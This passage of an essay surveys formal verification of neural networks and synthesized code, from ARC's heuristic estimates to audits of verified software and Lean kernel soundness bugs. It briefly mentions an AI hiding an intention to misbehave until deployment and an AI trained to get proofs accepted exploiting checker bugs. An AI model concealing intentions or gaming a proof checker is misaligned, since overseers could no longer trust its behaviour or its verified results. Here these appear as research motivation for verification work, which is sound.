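
### What stopped the proofs from getting shorter

The obstacle was "structureless noise", the many small contributions in a trained network that do not belong to any identified mechanism. They mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof that relies on this must justify it.

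Suppose a network adds up 100 small errors, each +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, the total will typically be around 10 in size, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 100. In the experiment, when the researchers simplified each of the matrices that determine attention instead of simplifying their product, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up.

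The same difficulty appeared in a network with a more complicated layer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had explained most of this kind of network, but not its layer of 512 relu units, which they had checked only by running it on every input. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates the area under a wave-shaped curve, with each unit supplying one rectangle. This let them bound the layer's error by going through the units once, without trying all pairs of inputs.

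The bounds were 48% to 70% of the average size of the quantity the layer computes, while the real error was 3% to 5%. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and the resulting errors partly cancel, but the researchers did not know how to account for that efficiently.

A readable explanation of a network is not enough to prove something useful about it. Two teams had published different accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations (ways of reordering a list). In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) could not get a useful accuracy bound from either. Their own, more complete account gave an accuracy bound of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects, in a third of the time it takes to run every input. As in proof-carrying code, their checking program does not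 assume that the explanation is correct, so a wrong explanation can weaken the bound but cannot make it false.

All of these networks are tiny, and people had to devise the proofs for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate proofs automatically from the output of a crosscoder, a second model trained to describe the activity in a network's layers as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. The paper tries this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories.

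The bounds are informative for single layers of ReLU-like units but vacuous for the whole model, so they rule nothing out there. One reason is that errors grow from layer to layer. If each layer can at most double an error, after ten layers the proof has to allow for an error 1,024 times as large. Another reason is that the features are entangled. On average, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total signal a unit receives, so a proof that follows one feature at a time leaves most of the signal unexplained.

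Penalising entanglement while training the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's share to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder described the network. This is encouraging because it suggests that some of the apparent entanglement comes from the description and not from the network. But the model is still very small by current standards, and the proof for it does not yet work.

Researchers can also build checkable structure into a network instead of looking for it after training. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that attempts to find checkable circuits in trained transformers failed, and sets out instead to "build the object we can verify". It aims to verify properties of individual circuits, such as whether irrelevant changes to the input can affect a circuit, rather than whole language models. This follows Omohundro's advice to design software for proof,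 but applies it to only part of a network.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to deal with the noise is to stop requiring a guarantee for the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded their project, works mainly on this approach. It looks for heuristic explanations, which support a calculated estimate of how a network behaves but do not prove it. In the example with 100 errors, someone using a heuristic argument would assume that the signs are unrelated until they found a reason to think otherwise, and would estimate a total near 0, give or take 10.

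This is different from testing. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference with the question of whether whole numbers below 2^30 more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each even case scores +1 and each odd case scores −1, and the goal is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 60. Someone who relies on sampling would assume that the rest look similar and estimate 60/1,000, or 0.06. ARC's approach starts by assuming that the two cases are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The unchecked scores are then expected to add up to zero, so the estimate is 60/2^30, or about 0.00000006. The true average is very close to zero.

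ARC avoids the sampler's assumption because an AI system might behave well in tests but badly in rare situations that people never try. An estimate based on the weights doesn't require the bad behaviour to show up in a test first.

The estimate can be wrong if the independence assumption is wrong. ARC conjectures that such failures always come from some structure rather than coincidence, and that an algorithm could use a description of that structure to correct the estimate.

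*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) reports ARC's main result so far, a method for estimating a network's average output without running it on any input. If the input to a relu unit follows the standard bell curve, the unit's average output can be calculated directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. A unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input also roughly follows a bell curve, and the calculation can continue. The method carries the averages and correlations forward layer by layer, along with corrections for how far the values depart from a bell curve.

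On networks with 256 units per layer, ARC's method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. It did especially well on rare events. With enough computing power for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for anything rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The method estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than that with a typical error below 30%.

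However, these networks were untrained and had random weights. The method also gets worse with depth. At eight hidden layers, its most detailed version, which should have been the most accurate, was less accurate than sampling. In the summer of 2026, ARC ran a public contest to improve on the method, using networks with 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in the first round were mostly variations of sampling, so the organisers made the networks wider and halved their depth for the second round.

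Trained networks are the real goal, and they are harder because training creates structure that breaks the assumption of independence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record this structure as it forms during training and pass it to the estimator. ARC acknowledges in its post that it does not yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

People also disagree about whether an explanation of a network would include the right structure. A commenter on the post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that a model's hidden intention to misbehave later may not improve its performance in training. The explanation has to include that intention reliably while leaving out countless other details that are also irrelevant to performance, and the commenter doesn't see how to do this. Someone who had since returned to ARC replied that the group's answers were much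 clearer in 2026 than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting.

ARC's work shows that an algorithm can sometimes get more information from a network's weights than from tests. It hasn't yet produced a guarantee, or even a good estimate, for a deep trained network.

### Proofs need structure, but not a human reader

The second premise of the case for code was that the tools work even if no one understands the code. The experiments with networks support this premise but also show that it is incomplete.

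An invariant expresses an understanding of a program in a form that a machine can check. In the proof about the counting loop, the key fact was that x is always even. The fact that larger numbers get more attention plays the same role in the proof about transformers. A person, an AI agent or an analyser has to find such facts.

Verification doesn't require a person to read the explanation of a network. According to a summary of *Competing with sampling*, a post in which ARC describes its aims, an explanation could be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. Proofs with millions of lines already work this way. But someone or something still has to find the structure that verification relies on.

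This also means that writing a network out as code does not by itself make it easier to verify. If an engineer printed each of the 138 million weights of the VGG16 image classifier as a line of arithmetic, the result would be explicit code but just as hard to verify. The Alignment Research Center post mentions a more extreme case. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its text than from running it. For a verifier that had only the scrambled code, it would be no better than weights.

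Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to extract programs from networks has one advantage over proving things about the networks directly. A proof about a network has to account for all of its noise, but an extracted program can leave the noise out. Once someone knows that the small transformer searches for the largest number and copies it, they can write a program of a few lines and prove it correct on every input. For the transformer itself, the best proof that avoided running every input guaranteed only 95.3% accuracy.

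But that works because the noise in the small transformer contributes nothing useful. In a large language model, the millions of small contributions that nobody can explain may be part of why the model performs well. An extracted program would then either leave them out and perform worse, or include them and become about as hard to verify as the network.

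## Does synthesized code stay analysable as it grows?

Nobody has synthesized a program that does the work of a general AI system, so the evidence comes from small tasks solved with both a network and explicit code. On those tasks the code is usually much easier to verify, though it often performs worse. Whether larger programs stay easier to verify depends more on how they are organised than on their length.

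### Decision trees that copy a network

A decision tree chooses an action by working through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained networks to play simple games and then copied their behaviour into trees. Their method, VIPER, repeats these steps and keeps the best tree:

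1. Let the current tree play, and record the situations that arise. In the first round the network plays instead.
2. Look up the action that the network would take in each situation.
3. Give more weight to situations in which a wrong action would be costly.
4. Train a new tree on everything collected so far.

The weighting keeps the trees small because a tree doesn't have to copy choices that hardly matter. To play the Atari game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for an older method without the weighting.

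Each leaf of such a tree covers a box of inputs. To find how much an input can change before the action changes, a tool computes the distance to the nearest box with a different action. This took just under 3 seconds per situation on the 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds on the larger one, which has ten times as many nodes and took about thirteen times as long. The larger tree has 3,984 leaves, while a network with only 12 ReLU units can have 4,096 cases.

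The network verifier Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes to answer the same question about a network in four situations, and timed out after an hour in a fifth. The tree copied a different network. Network verifiers have also improved a lot since 2018, so the gap for networks this small has probably narrowed.

Bastani and colleagues also built a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A decision tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in tests. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. After the researchers added one node, the solver proved in under 5 seconds that the new tree never loses. The original network did not fail from that starting position, but they could not tell whether it failed from others.

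These proofs don't require anyone to follow the tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people cannot follow VIPER's deep trees, even though explicit rules determine each action.

### Formulas in place of neural controllers

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* uses even simpler programs for 15 control tasks. Each program has one to four formulas, with conditions that select which one to use. One program keeps a pendulum upright by applying a force of −12.05η − 5.87ω, where η is the pendulum's angle and ω is how fast it is turning.

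The proof relies on an invariant, here a region of angles and speeds that includes every starting position and no fallen one. The pendulum never leaves this region while the program is in control, so the proof covers an unlimited number of steps.

All 15 programs were safe but slower than the networks at bringing the system to a steady state. The median program took 36% longer, and the slowest, for a self-driving car, took 3.5 times as long. The researchers therefore kept the networks and used the programs as shields. At each step, the shield predicts where the network's chosen action would lead and substitutes the program's action if the result lies outside the safe region. In 1,000 simulated runs, the pendulum's network failed 60 times on its own and never with the shield, which replaced the network's action only 65 times.

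### Programs recovered from a network's memory

VIPER and the shields copy what a network does without looking inside it. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead extracted programs from the internal state of small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry numbers forward as memory.

One network had learned to add binary numbers. Its memory values fell into four tight clusters, which the method interpreted as two bits representing the current digit of the answer and the carry. It then tabulated how each input changed these bits and searched for short formulas that matched the table. This produced about a dozen lines of Python that perform ordinary column addition. Tegmark described this program in his talk, and his group proved it correct with Dafny.

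The method recovered programs for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed when a network's memory was too noisy to give an exact table, or when the network stored information as continuous quantities. For example, it could not recover a program that tracks which number has appeared most often. The 32 programs lost no accuracy, because the researchers counted only perfect ones. They had also left out any task that a network failed to learn perfectly.

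This table compares some of the programs from the three projects with the networks they came from. For the pendulum and the cars, the comparison is with a network that has a shield, and the times include the search for the program.

| Task | Program | What the proof covers | Time | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | Tree, 31 nodes before repair | Never loses, after one repair | Under 5 seconds | Equal |
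| Atari Pong | Tree, 769 nodes | Small changes to five inputs | Under 3 seconds each | Equal |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Tree, 3 nodes | Pole stays up for ten steps, with simplified physics | 1.5 seconds | Equal |
| Simulated running robot | Tree, 9,757 nodes | No proof reported | – | 4% lower |
| Pendulum | 3 formulas | Never swings too far | 18 minutes | 33% slower |
| Self-driving car | 1 formula | Never leaves the road | 3 minutes | 3.5 times as slow |
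| Line of eight cars | 1 formula | Cars keep a safe distance | 20 minutes | 44% slower |
| Binary addition | Loop with two bits | Correct for all inputs | Manual proof | Equal |

There is no proof for the largest tree, which controls a robot. Checking its response to a single input would still be quick, but proving that the robot never falls would require following its movements over time, and each step can multiply the number of cases. Even the 769-node Pong tree, with 385 leaves, allows up to 148,225 combinations of leaves over two steps. An invariant avoids this growth, but a person or program has to find one.

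### Language models that write simulators

In more recent work, a language model often writes the program directly. Much of this work concerns code world models, programs that predict how an environment will respond to an action. A planner runs the program to try out many sequences of actions before choosing one. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) says this use of code enables formal verification, but several prominent systems only test the code.

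In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten games and five recorded matches of each. The model wrote a Python simulator for each game and revised any simulator that failed to reproduce the recordings. In nine of the ten games, a planner using these simulators beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly.

The exceptionally complicated game was gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages. After 500 calls to the language model, the simulator for gin rummy predicted only about three-quarters of the test moves correctly, while a simple form of poker took about four calls. The rules of gin rummy fit on a page or two, so this is not encouraging for larger tasks, although newer models would probably do better.

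Researchers sometimes call a code world model "verified" when it has only passed tests. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a program passes if it runs on chosen inputs without breaking a set of declared invariants, with an optional review by a second language model. When a small model wrote the programs, every program passed, but none had all its rules right. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that passing does not show the rules are correct.

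Tests are especially likely to miss rare events. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) describes a simulated cart with a wall between it and a large reward. If a random test run hits the wall with probability r, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)^N. With r = 1% and 40 runs, that is 67%. If they all miss it, a simulator without the wall would pass every test, and a planner using that simulator would drive the cart into the wall and keep it there.

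When the recordings did include a collision, OpenAI's GPT-5 models recovered the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. But when the obstacle was a patch of ground instead of a wall, language models failed to recover its shape and position in all 156 attempts.

### World models with machine-checked proofs

Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, prove theorems about the rules a language model has learned. They use ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid games in which players must discover the rules and goals. A Claude model explores each game and writes its guesses as Python rules. It can't make another move until every rule fits everything it has seen. It then simplifies the rules and translates them into Lean.

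The system completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games, and the Lean versions reproduced its winning moves. The median game needed only six object types and ten rules.

One game has four kinds of button that move coloured tiles. The system first described them with eleven rules, then replaced these with a single rule that every button only rearranges the tiles. The number of tiles of each colour therefore never changes. If a level needs a yellow tile and someone recolours the only one, no sequence of button presses can win the level. Proofs about impossible versions of the game needed between a third and half as many lemmas (intermediate results) with the single rule as with the eleven.

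This is good evidence that a synthesizer can make its own code easier to analyse. In another game, the simplified rules also predicted new situations better, accepting more than 99% of valid moves, up from about 70% or less before. Simplifying code to make proofs easier therefore doesn't always reduce performance. But the game's designers had built it from a few regular mechanisms, which the system only had to rediscover. Code for a general AI system might not contain such a simple pattern.

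### A network's weights written out as code

Printing a network's weights as lines of arithmetic produces explicit code but doesn't make the network easier to verify, as the VGG16 example showed. Two programs that Michaud and colleagues extracted from a much smaller network show what such code lacks. The network had learned to add up the last five numbers in a list, and they extracted one program before simplifying the network and one after.

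In the simplified program, five variables hold the last five numbers. Each pass through the loop shifts them one place and adds them up. In the other program, the variables start at values such as 198 and 483, and each pass updates them with formulas such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. Both programs always give the same answer.

Suppose every number in the list is between 0 and 9. An analyser that tracks only intervals can show that the simplified program's output is always between 0 and 45. It doesn't track how the other program's variables relate to each other, so the interval it computes for that program nearly triples in width on each pass. By the twentieth number, the interval is more than four billion wide.

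An analyser that tracks linear relations between variables could recover the correct range, because the messy program only adds and subtracts. A transcribed language model would contain billions of multiplications and a huge number of conditionals, and nobody knows which relations an analyser would need to track to stay precise.

We should expect messy code by default. Michaud and colleagues suggest that networks usually store whole numbers in a messy form because there are many more messy encodings than simple ones. Code can also be written to defeat analysers.

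### A small interpreter and a million learned rules

A chemical plant could be controlled by a million learned rules, such as "if the pressure is above 8 and valve 3 is closed, open valve 3". A short program, the interpreter, would repeatedly find the first rule whose condition is true and carry out its action. Engineers could prove that the interpreter always finds the first matching rule, finishes each search and never reads outside the table of rules. These proofs would not show that the plant is safe, because the rules themselves could still cause an explosion.

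As with a network's weights, a tool has to treat the rules as part of the program to prove anything useful about the plant.

Some properties are easy to check even for a million rules. If checking that a rule never opens a forbidden valve takes a thousandth of a second, a computer can check them all in about 17 minutes. But an accident may require two rules to act in sequence, such as when one opens a valve that the other assumes is closed. There are a trillion ordered pairs of rules, which would take about 32 years to check at the same speed, and checking all longer sequences this way would be infeasible.

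Again, an invariant can avoid this growth. Pan and colleagues used the same idea to prove that some levels of a game could not be won. They set each level's budget one unit below the cost of the cheapest win. One way to prove such a level impossible is to assign each state a number V, a claimed minimum for the remaining cost, which is zero at the goal. Lean then checks that no single move lowers V by more than the move costs. Every winning sequence therefore costs at least as much as V at the start, so the level cannot be won if that value exceeds the budget.

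The system proved its levels impossible in all six runs. In twelve runs with ordinary coding tools, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never produced a proof.

This method checks individual moves but covers sequences of any length, so a large rule base may still be verifiable. The method still needs a suitable V, which is much harder to find for a million rules with no common pattern than for ten rules that describe a designed game.

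The proofs also apply only to the rules as the system learned them. In two of the six runs, the rules were wrong and the proved minimum was too high. One proof gave a minimum cost of 20 when the level could be won for 19, because the system had not learned that the player's block collects any fuel it grows onto. When the researchers revealed that a lower-cost win existed, the system found and corrected the faulty rules in both runs and proved the right minimum.

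Each proof depends on named rules, and listing them can help find errors. In a separate test, the researchers planted one wrong rule in a model and asked Claude to find a move that exposed it. Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 attempts without a list of the rules the proof used, and in 29 of 42 with one. A million-line proof could depend on too many rules for such a list to help much, but the list would still offer more guidance than a neural network's weights do when the network makes a mistake.

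### Verified code that calls a learned model

Many systems combine code with a network. In *Code World Model* (2026), for example, code written by an AI agent tracks events in a simulated world, and a learned video model renders them. A proof about the code would not show that the video was accurate.

The same problem is more serious in a car. Engineers might prove that the car brakes whenever its camera network reports a pedestrian. The proof doesn't cover pedestrians the network misses, so it keeps people safe only if the network works.

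*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) proposes proving such assumptions. Neuro-symbolic code is ordinary code that calls a neural network. As in proof-carrying code, the program comes with its proofs, which here follow the three steps for bridging the embedding gap.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues apply this in *Vehicle* to a simulated car on a straight road extending 3 metres to either side of its centre line. A crosswind, whose speed changes by at most 1 per step, pushes the car sideways. A sensor measures the car's position to within 0.25 metres. A small network receives the current and previous readings and returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity.

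At each step, the car's sideways position changes by its own velocity plus the wind speed. Combining two steps gives:

next position = (c + 2 × current reading − previous reading) + change in wind − 2 × current error + previous error

The change in wind can move the car by at most 1 metre, and the two sensor errors by at most 0.5 and 0.25 metres, which adds up to at most 1.75 metres. The car therefore stays on the road if the network keeps the part in brackets between −1.25 and 1.25. The network has to do this whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, because a car up to 3 metres from the centre can produce such a reading.

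The researchers proved the argument about the car in Agda, an interactive prover. Their tool, Vehicle, translated the condition on the network into the scaled numbers the network uses, so that a reading of 3.25 metres became 0.90625. It then used the network verifier Marabou to search for any pair of readings that broke the condition. Because none existed, the Agda proof could use the condition as a fact.

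This removes the assumption about the network, but only because a verifier could handle the network and someone could write the condition as an inequality. According to Daggitt and colleagues, interactive provers on their own have handled networks of only a few hundred units, so the method has to rely on specialised verifiers. It shares the limits of those verifiers, which can't yet prove much about a language model.

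It also makes the verifier part of the trusted base. Komendantskaya describes work to change this by having Marabou output a proof that a small checker tests. Researchers proved the checker correct in another prover, Imandra. Networks also often fail to learn the required property from examples alone. Vehicle can turn the specification into a training objective, which encourages the network to satisfy the property but doesn't guarantee that it will.

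Another option is a shield, which is code that blocks any action that would take the system out of its safe region. Its proof needs no assumption about the network, because the shield checks every action. The same approach could work for a language model that writes database queries. A short program could check that each query reads only permitted tables, and engineers could prove that program correct without examining the language model. But a shield works only when code can detect a bad output, and no short program can determine whether medical advice is honest.

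### Searching only for programs that tools can verify

A developer can limit a synthesizer's search to a restricted language, to functions with contracts, or to programs that come with proofs. An enormous program that transcribes a neural network's weights might compute the right answers, but the developer would reject it if it had no proof of the required property.

Restricting the language can make synthesized code much easier to analyse. The search that produced the shields for the control tasks considered only simple formulas with simple conditions, so each candidate suited the verification tool. The restriction also led to the slower performance shown in the table.

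It is also hard to choose how restricted the language should be, because it can be too simple to express a proof or so rich that the search runs out of time. In those experiments, the invariants were polynomials, and the researchers had to limit their degree. For the pendulum, degree 2 was too simple, and the tool found no invariant within two hours, but with degree 4 it took 23 seconds. For the line of eight cars, the tool took about 3 minutes with degree 2 and 9 minutes with degree 4, but it ran out of time with degree 8.

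A restricted language does not rule out the interpreter with a million rules, because even a very simple language can include a large table. Requiring contracts may not rule it out either, since almost any set of rules will satisfy a contract that specifies only that the program returns the name of a valve. The restriction has to include a proof of the property that people care about.

Requiring such a proof shifts the difficulty to the search, and AxDafny's low success rate on hard programming problems suggests how hard that search can be. The rate will rise as models improve, but some useful programs will probably remain much easier to write than to prove.

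Networks can make the search easier. In one version of the pendulum task with a limit on the force, the researchers could not train a safe linear formula directly, but they quickly found one by first training a network and using it as a guide. This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that networks are useful for learning even if code replaces them afterwards.

### Can broad competence fit in such code?

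Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. Results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are consistent with this, but also suggest that much of the competence stays in the network.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of an AI agent on the 25 public games. One kept notes about each game in plain text. Another also had to maintain a working simulator, a third had to simplify its simulator regularly, and the last also had to reproduce every past observation exactly. All four could write and run code.

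The version with exact checks scored highest with both main models at both effort levels. However, it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version, and its lead over the next best version was sometimes less than two points. Model and effort mattered much more. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34 with the weaker model at lower effort to 73 with the stronger one at higher effort. Merely requiring a simulator lowered the score in three of the four comparisons with the text version.

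The text version completed every level and scored 96 when run with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort. The version with exact checks scored 99. Rodionov notes that this model came out after the games became public, so they may have been in its training data.

In these systems, and in Pan and colleagues' system, a language model writes a new program for each game, so no single program can play all of them. A proof about one of these programs can be valuable, but it doesn't cover the network that explores the next game and writes the next program. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan would require much more, because the deployed system would have to work without that network.

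The tasks also suit explicit rules. Schwoebel and colleagues limit their approach to worlds whose state fits in a list of named quantities, such as prices and positions, and leave worlds represented as pixels to learned models. Pan and colleagues say that hidden information, delayed feedback and randomness still need testing. None of these experiments produced code that can recognise a face or hold a conversation, so they offer little evidence that a verified program could do either as well as a network.

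## How do verified programs still fail?

A verified program can fail in three ways. The fault may be in a part that nobody verified. It may be in the trusted base, which is everything the proof assumes to be correct. Or the specification may omit or misstate what people wanted, so that the program meets it and still misbehaves. Researchers have found examples of all three in software written by experts and by AI.

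### The audit of lean-zip

Many programs use the C library zlib to compress data. In early 2026, AI agents rewrote it in Lean with little human guidance. They first produced a simple version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem of this library, lean-zip, is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data under 1 GiB and at every compression level. According to de Moura, the size limit exists because the agents needed a cap on the number of steps for the proof and chose one that was large enough. In a later version, which Lean presented in June 2026, the caller chooses the limit.

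The theorem would also be true of two functions that returned their input unchanged. It covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker could send a file made another way.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an audit from April 2026. The auditor removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent then ran fuzzers, tools that try many altered inputs and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times and found no memory error in the verified part. They found two faults elsewhere, and a 156-byte ZIP file is enough to trigger either one.

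One bug was in the archive parser, which had not been verified. A ZIP file's header records the size of the compressed data in the file, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. A header with a recorded size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on and that the proofs assume to be correct. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2^64 − 1, the largest value an unsigned 64-bit integer can hold, the sum wraps round to 23, the same kind of integer overflow as in the binary search bug. The program then reads the file into a block that is far too small and overwrites whatever lies beyond it.

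The clean result for the verified code is encouraging, but the theorems may explain only part of it. Lean, like safe Rust, rules out most memory errors by design, and the audit did not include an unverified Lean program for comparison. The fuzzers also checked mainly for crashes, so they hardly tested whether the decompressed data was right.

### Compiler bugs outside the proof

CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what a program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and ten other compilers. Their tool generated random C programs that each had only one correct result, compiled them with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years, and every compiler,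 including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at least once.

Six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its front end, which its developers had not verified. One affected the comparison −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but CompCert's output treated it as false.

Two more bugs came from the trusted base. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction. The compiler therefore generated that instruction with −44,432, which is below the minimum of −32,768. The assembler, which processes the compiler's output, rejected the instruction, so this mistake did no harm.

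CompCert's optimisation passes had no such bugs, although those of all the other compilers did. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong code in the version under development. This is stronger evidence than the lean-zip audit, because the tests looked for wrong results and were also run on unverified compilers.

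### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so that the service survives if one of them fails. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16:

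| System | Connecting code | Specification | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 |

None of the bugs were in the protocols. The code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk had the most bugs. In Verdi, for example, this code erased the old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

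One of Verdi's bugs, which is hard to classify, was in a function generated from verified code. The function used more stack memory for each log entry that a recovering computer had missed. Once the computer was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The proof covered the function's result but did not cover its memory use.

IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once. If the network delivered "add 1" twice, the specification allowed a counter to go up by 2. The program did guard against this, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the guard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. Users therefore could not infer from the word "verified" that each request would take effect only once. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it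 a bug, because an application could remove duplicates itself.

The worst problem with the tools was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier. It stopped reading the output after a message that reported no errors, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. IronFleet also shipped with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. Together, these bugs could let any program pass verification, even one that asserted something false.

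For comparison, the researchers went through a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs in the sample, 12 (about 2%) were protocol bugs, while 390 were in storage and management tools. A proof that covered only the protocol would have left nearly all of these bugs in place. The unverified systems are much larger and have many more users than the verified ones, so comparing the two groups' bug counts does not measure how much the proofs helped.

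### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

Cryspen develops cryptographic libraries and verifies parts of them. In November 2025, its library libcrux turned out to give wrong results on certain platforms. The following February, the security firm Symbolic Software announced that it had found more problems and submitted fixes, and its *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) cited the November bug.

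In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) responded for Cryspen that proofs cover only the verified modules and that recent bugs had been in unverified parts. Bhargavan wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Bhargavan's example was HACL\*, an older library with 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but bugs in the unverified code were more common.

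Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One is a rounding mistake. To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, a program can add N/2, divide by N and drop the remainder. The specification divides by 2^d but adds 1,664, which is the right amount for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. With d = 1, an input of 0 gives 1,664/2 = 832, when the answer should be 0.

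These are some of the flaws that the two sides argued about:

| Flaw | Location | Was the running program wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results on some platforms | Unverified fallback code | Yes |
| A 32-bit message counter wraps round to zero | Unverified code | Yes |
| One malformed message crashes the program | Unverified code | Yes |
| Wrong rounding | ML-KEM specification | No |
| Missing step in encryption | ML-KEM specification | No |
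| Claim that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | ML-KEM proof | No error reported |

The Rust program rounded correctly but its specification did not, and a completed proof would have exposed the mismatch. It went unnoticed because the build settings made the prover accept the relevant module without checking it. The default settings also skipped the module containing the false claim about 12-bit numbers, because checking it was slow. Cryspen's status page still listed that module as fully verified.

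Bhargavan's statement therefore still holds for the code that runs, but not for the specifications and proofs around it. The inaccurate status page seems more serious to me than any of the three errors, because users could not tell which proofs anyone had checked.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, and they disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen closed all four fixes that Symbolic Software proposed, while Bhargavan asks reviewers to work constructively and be patient. The technical claims are easier to settle because the code is public.

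In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Kobeissi counts thirteen flaws in total, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the projects differed a lot in how clearly they documented their limits and whether they kept re-running their proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examines hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code for the prover. Hax is part of the trusted base because a mistranslation could produce a valid proof about a different program.

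### False proofs that passed the checker

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two serious bugs in the kernel, the small program that checks Lean proofs. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they fixed it on 22 July (Lean, 2026). To exploit it, hostile code had to run in the same process as the kernel. The second, fixed on 28 July, could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even under the procedure the developers recommend for checking proofs from an untrusted source.

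Independent checkers are the usual defence against kernel bugs. One such checker, nanoda, is a separate kernel written in Rust, and it did not have the bug that Lean fixed on 28 July. But *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that a bogus proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The proof exploited a different bug in each, so two checkers can accept the same false proof even when they have no bug in common.

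An honest author is very unlikely to hit two such bugs by accident, but an AI system trained to get proofs accepted might find them. Each extra checker makes this harder, since the same false proof has to pass all of them.

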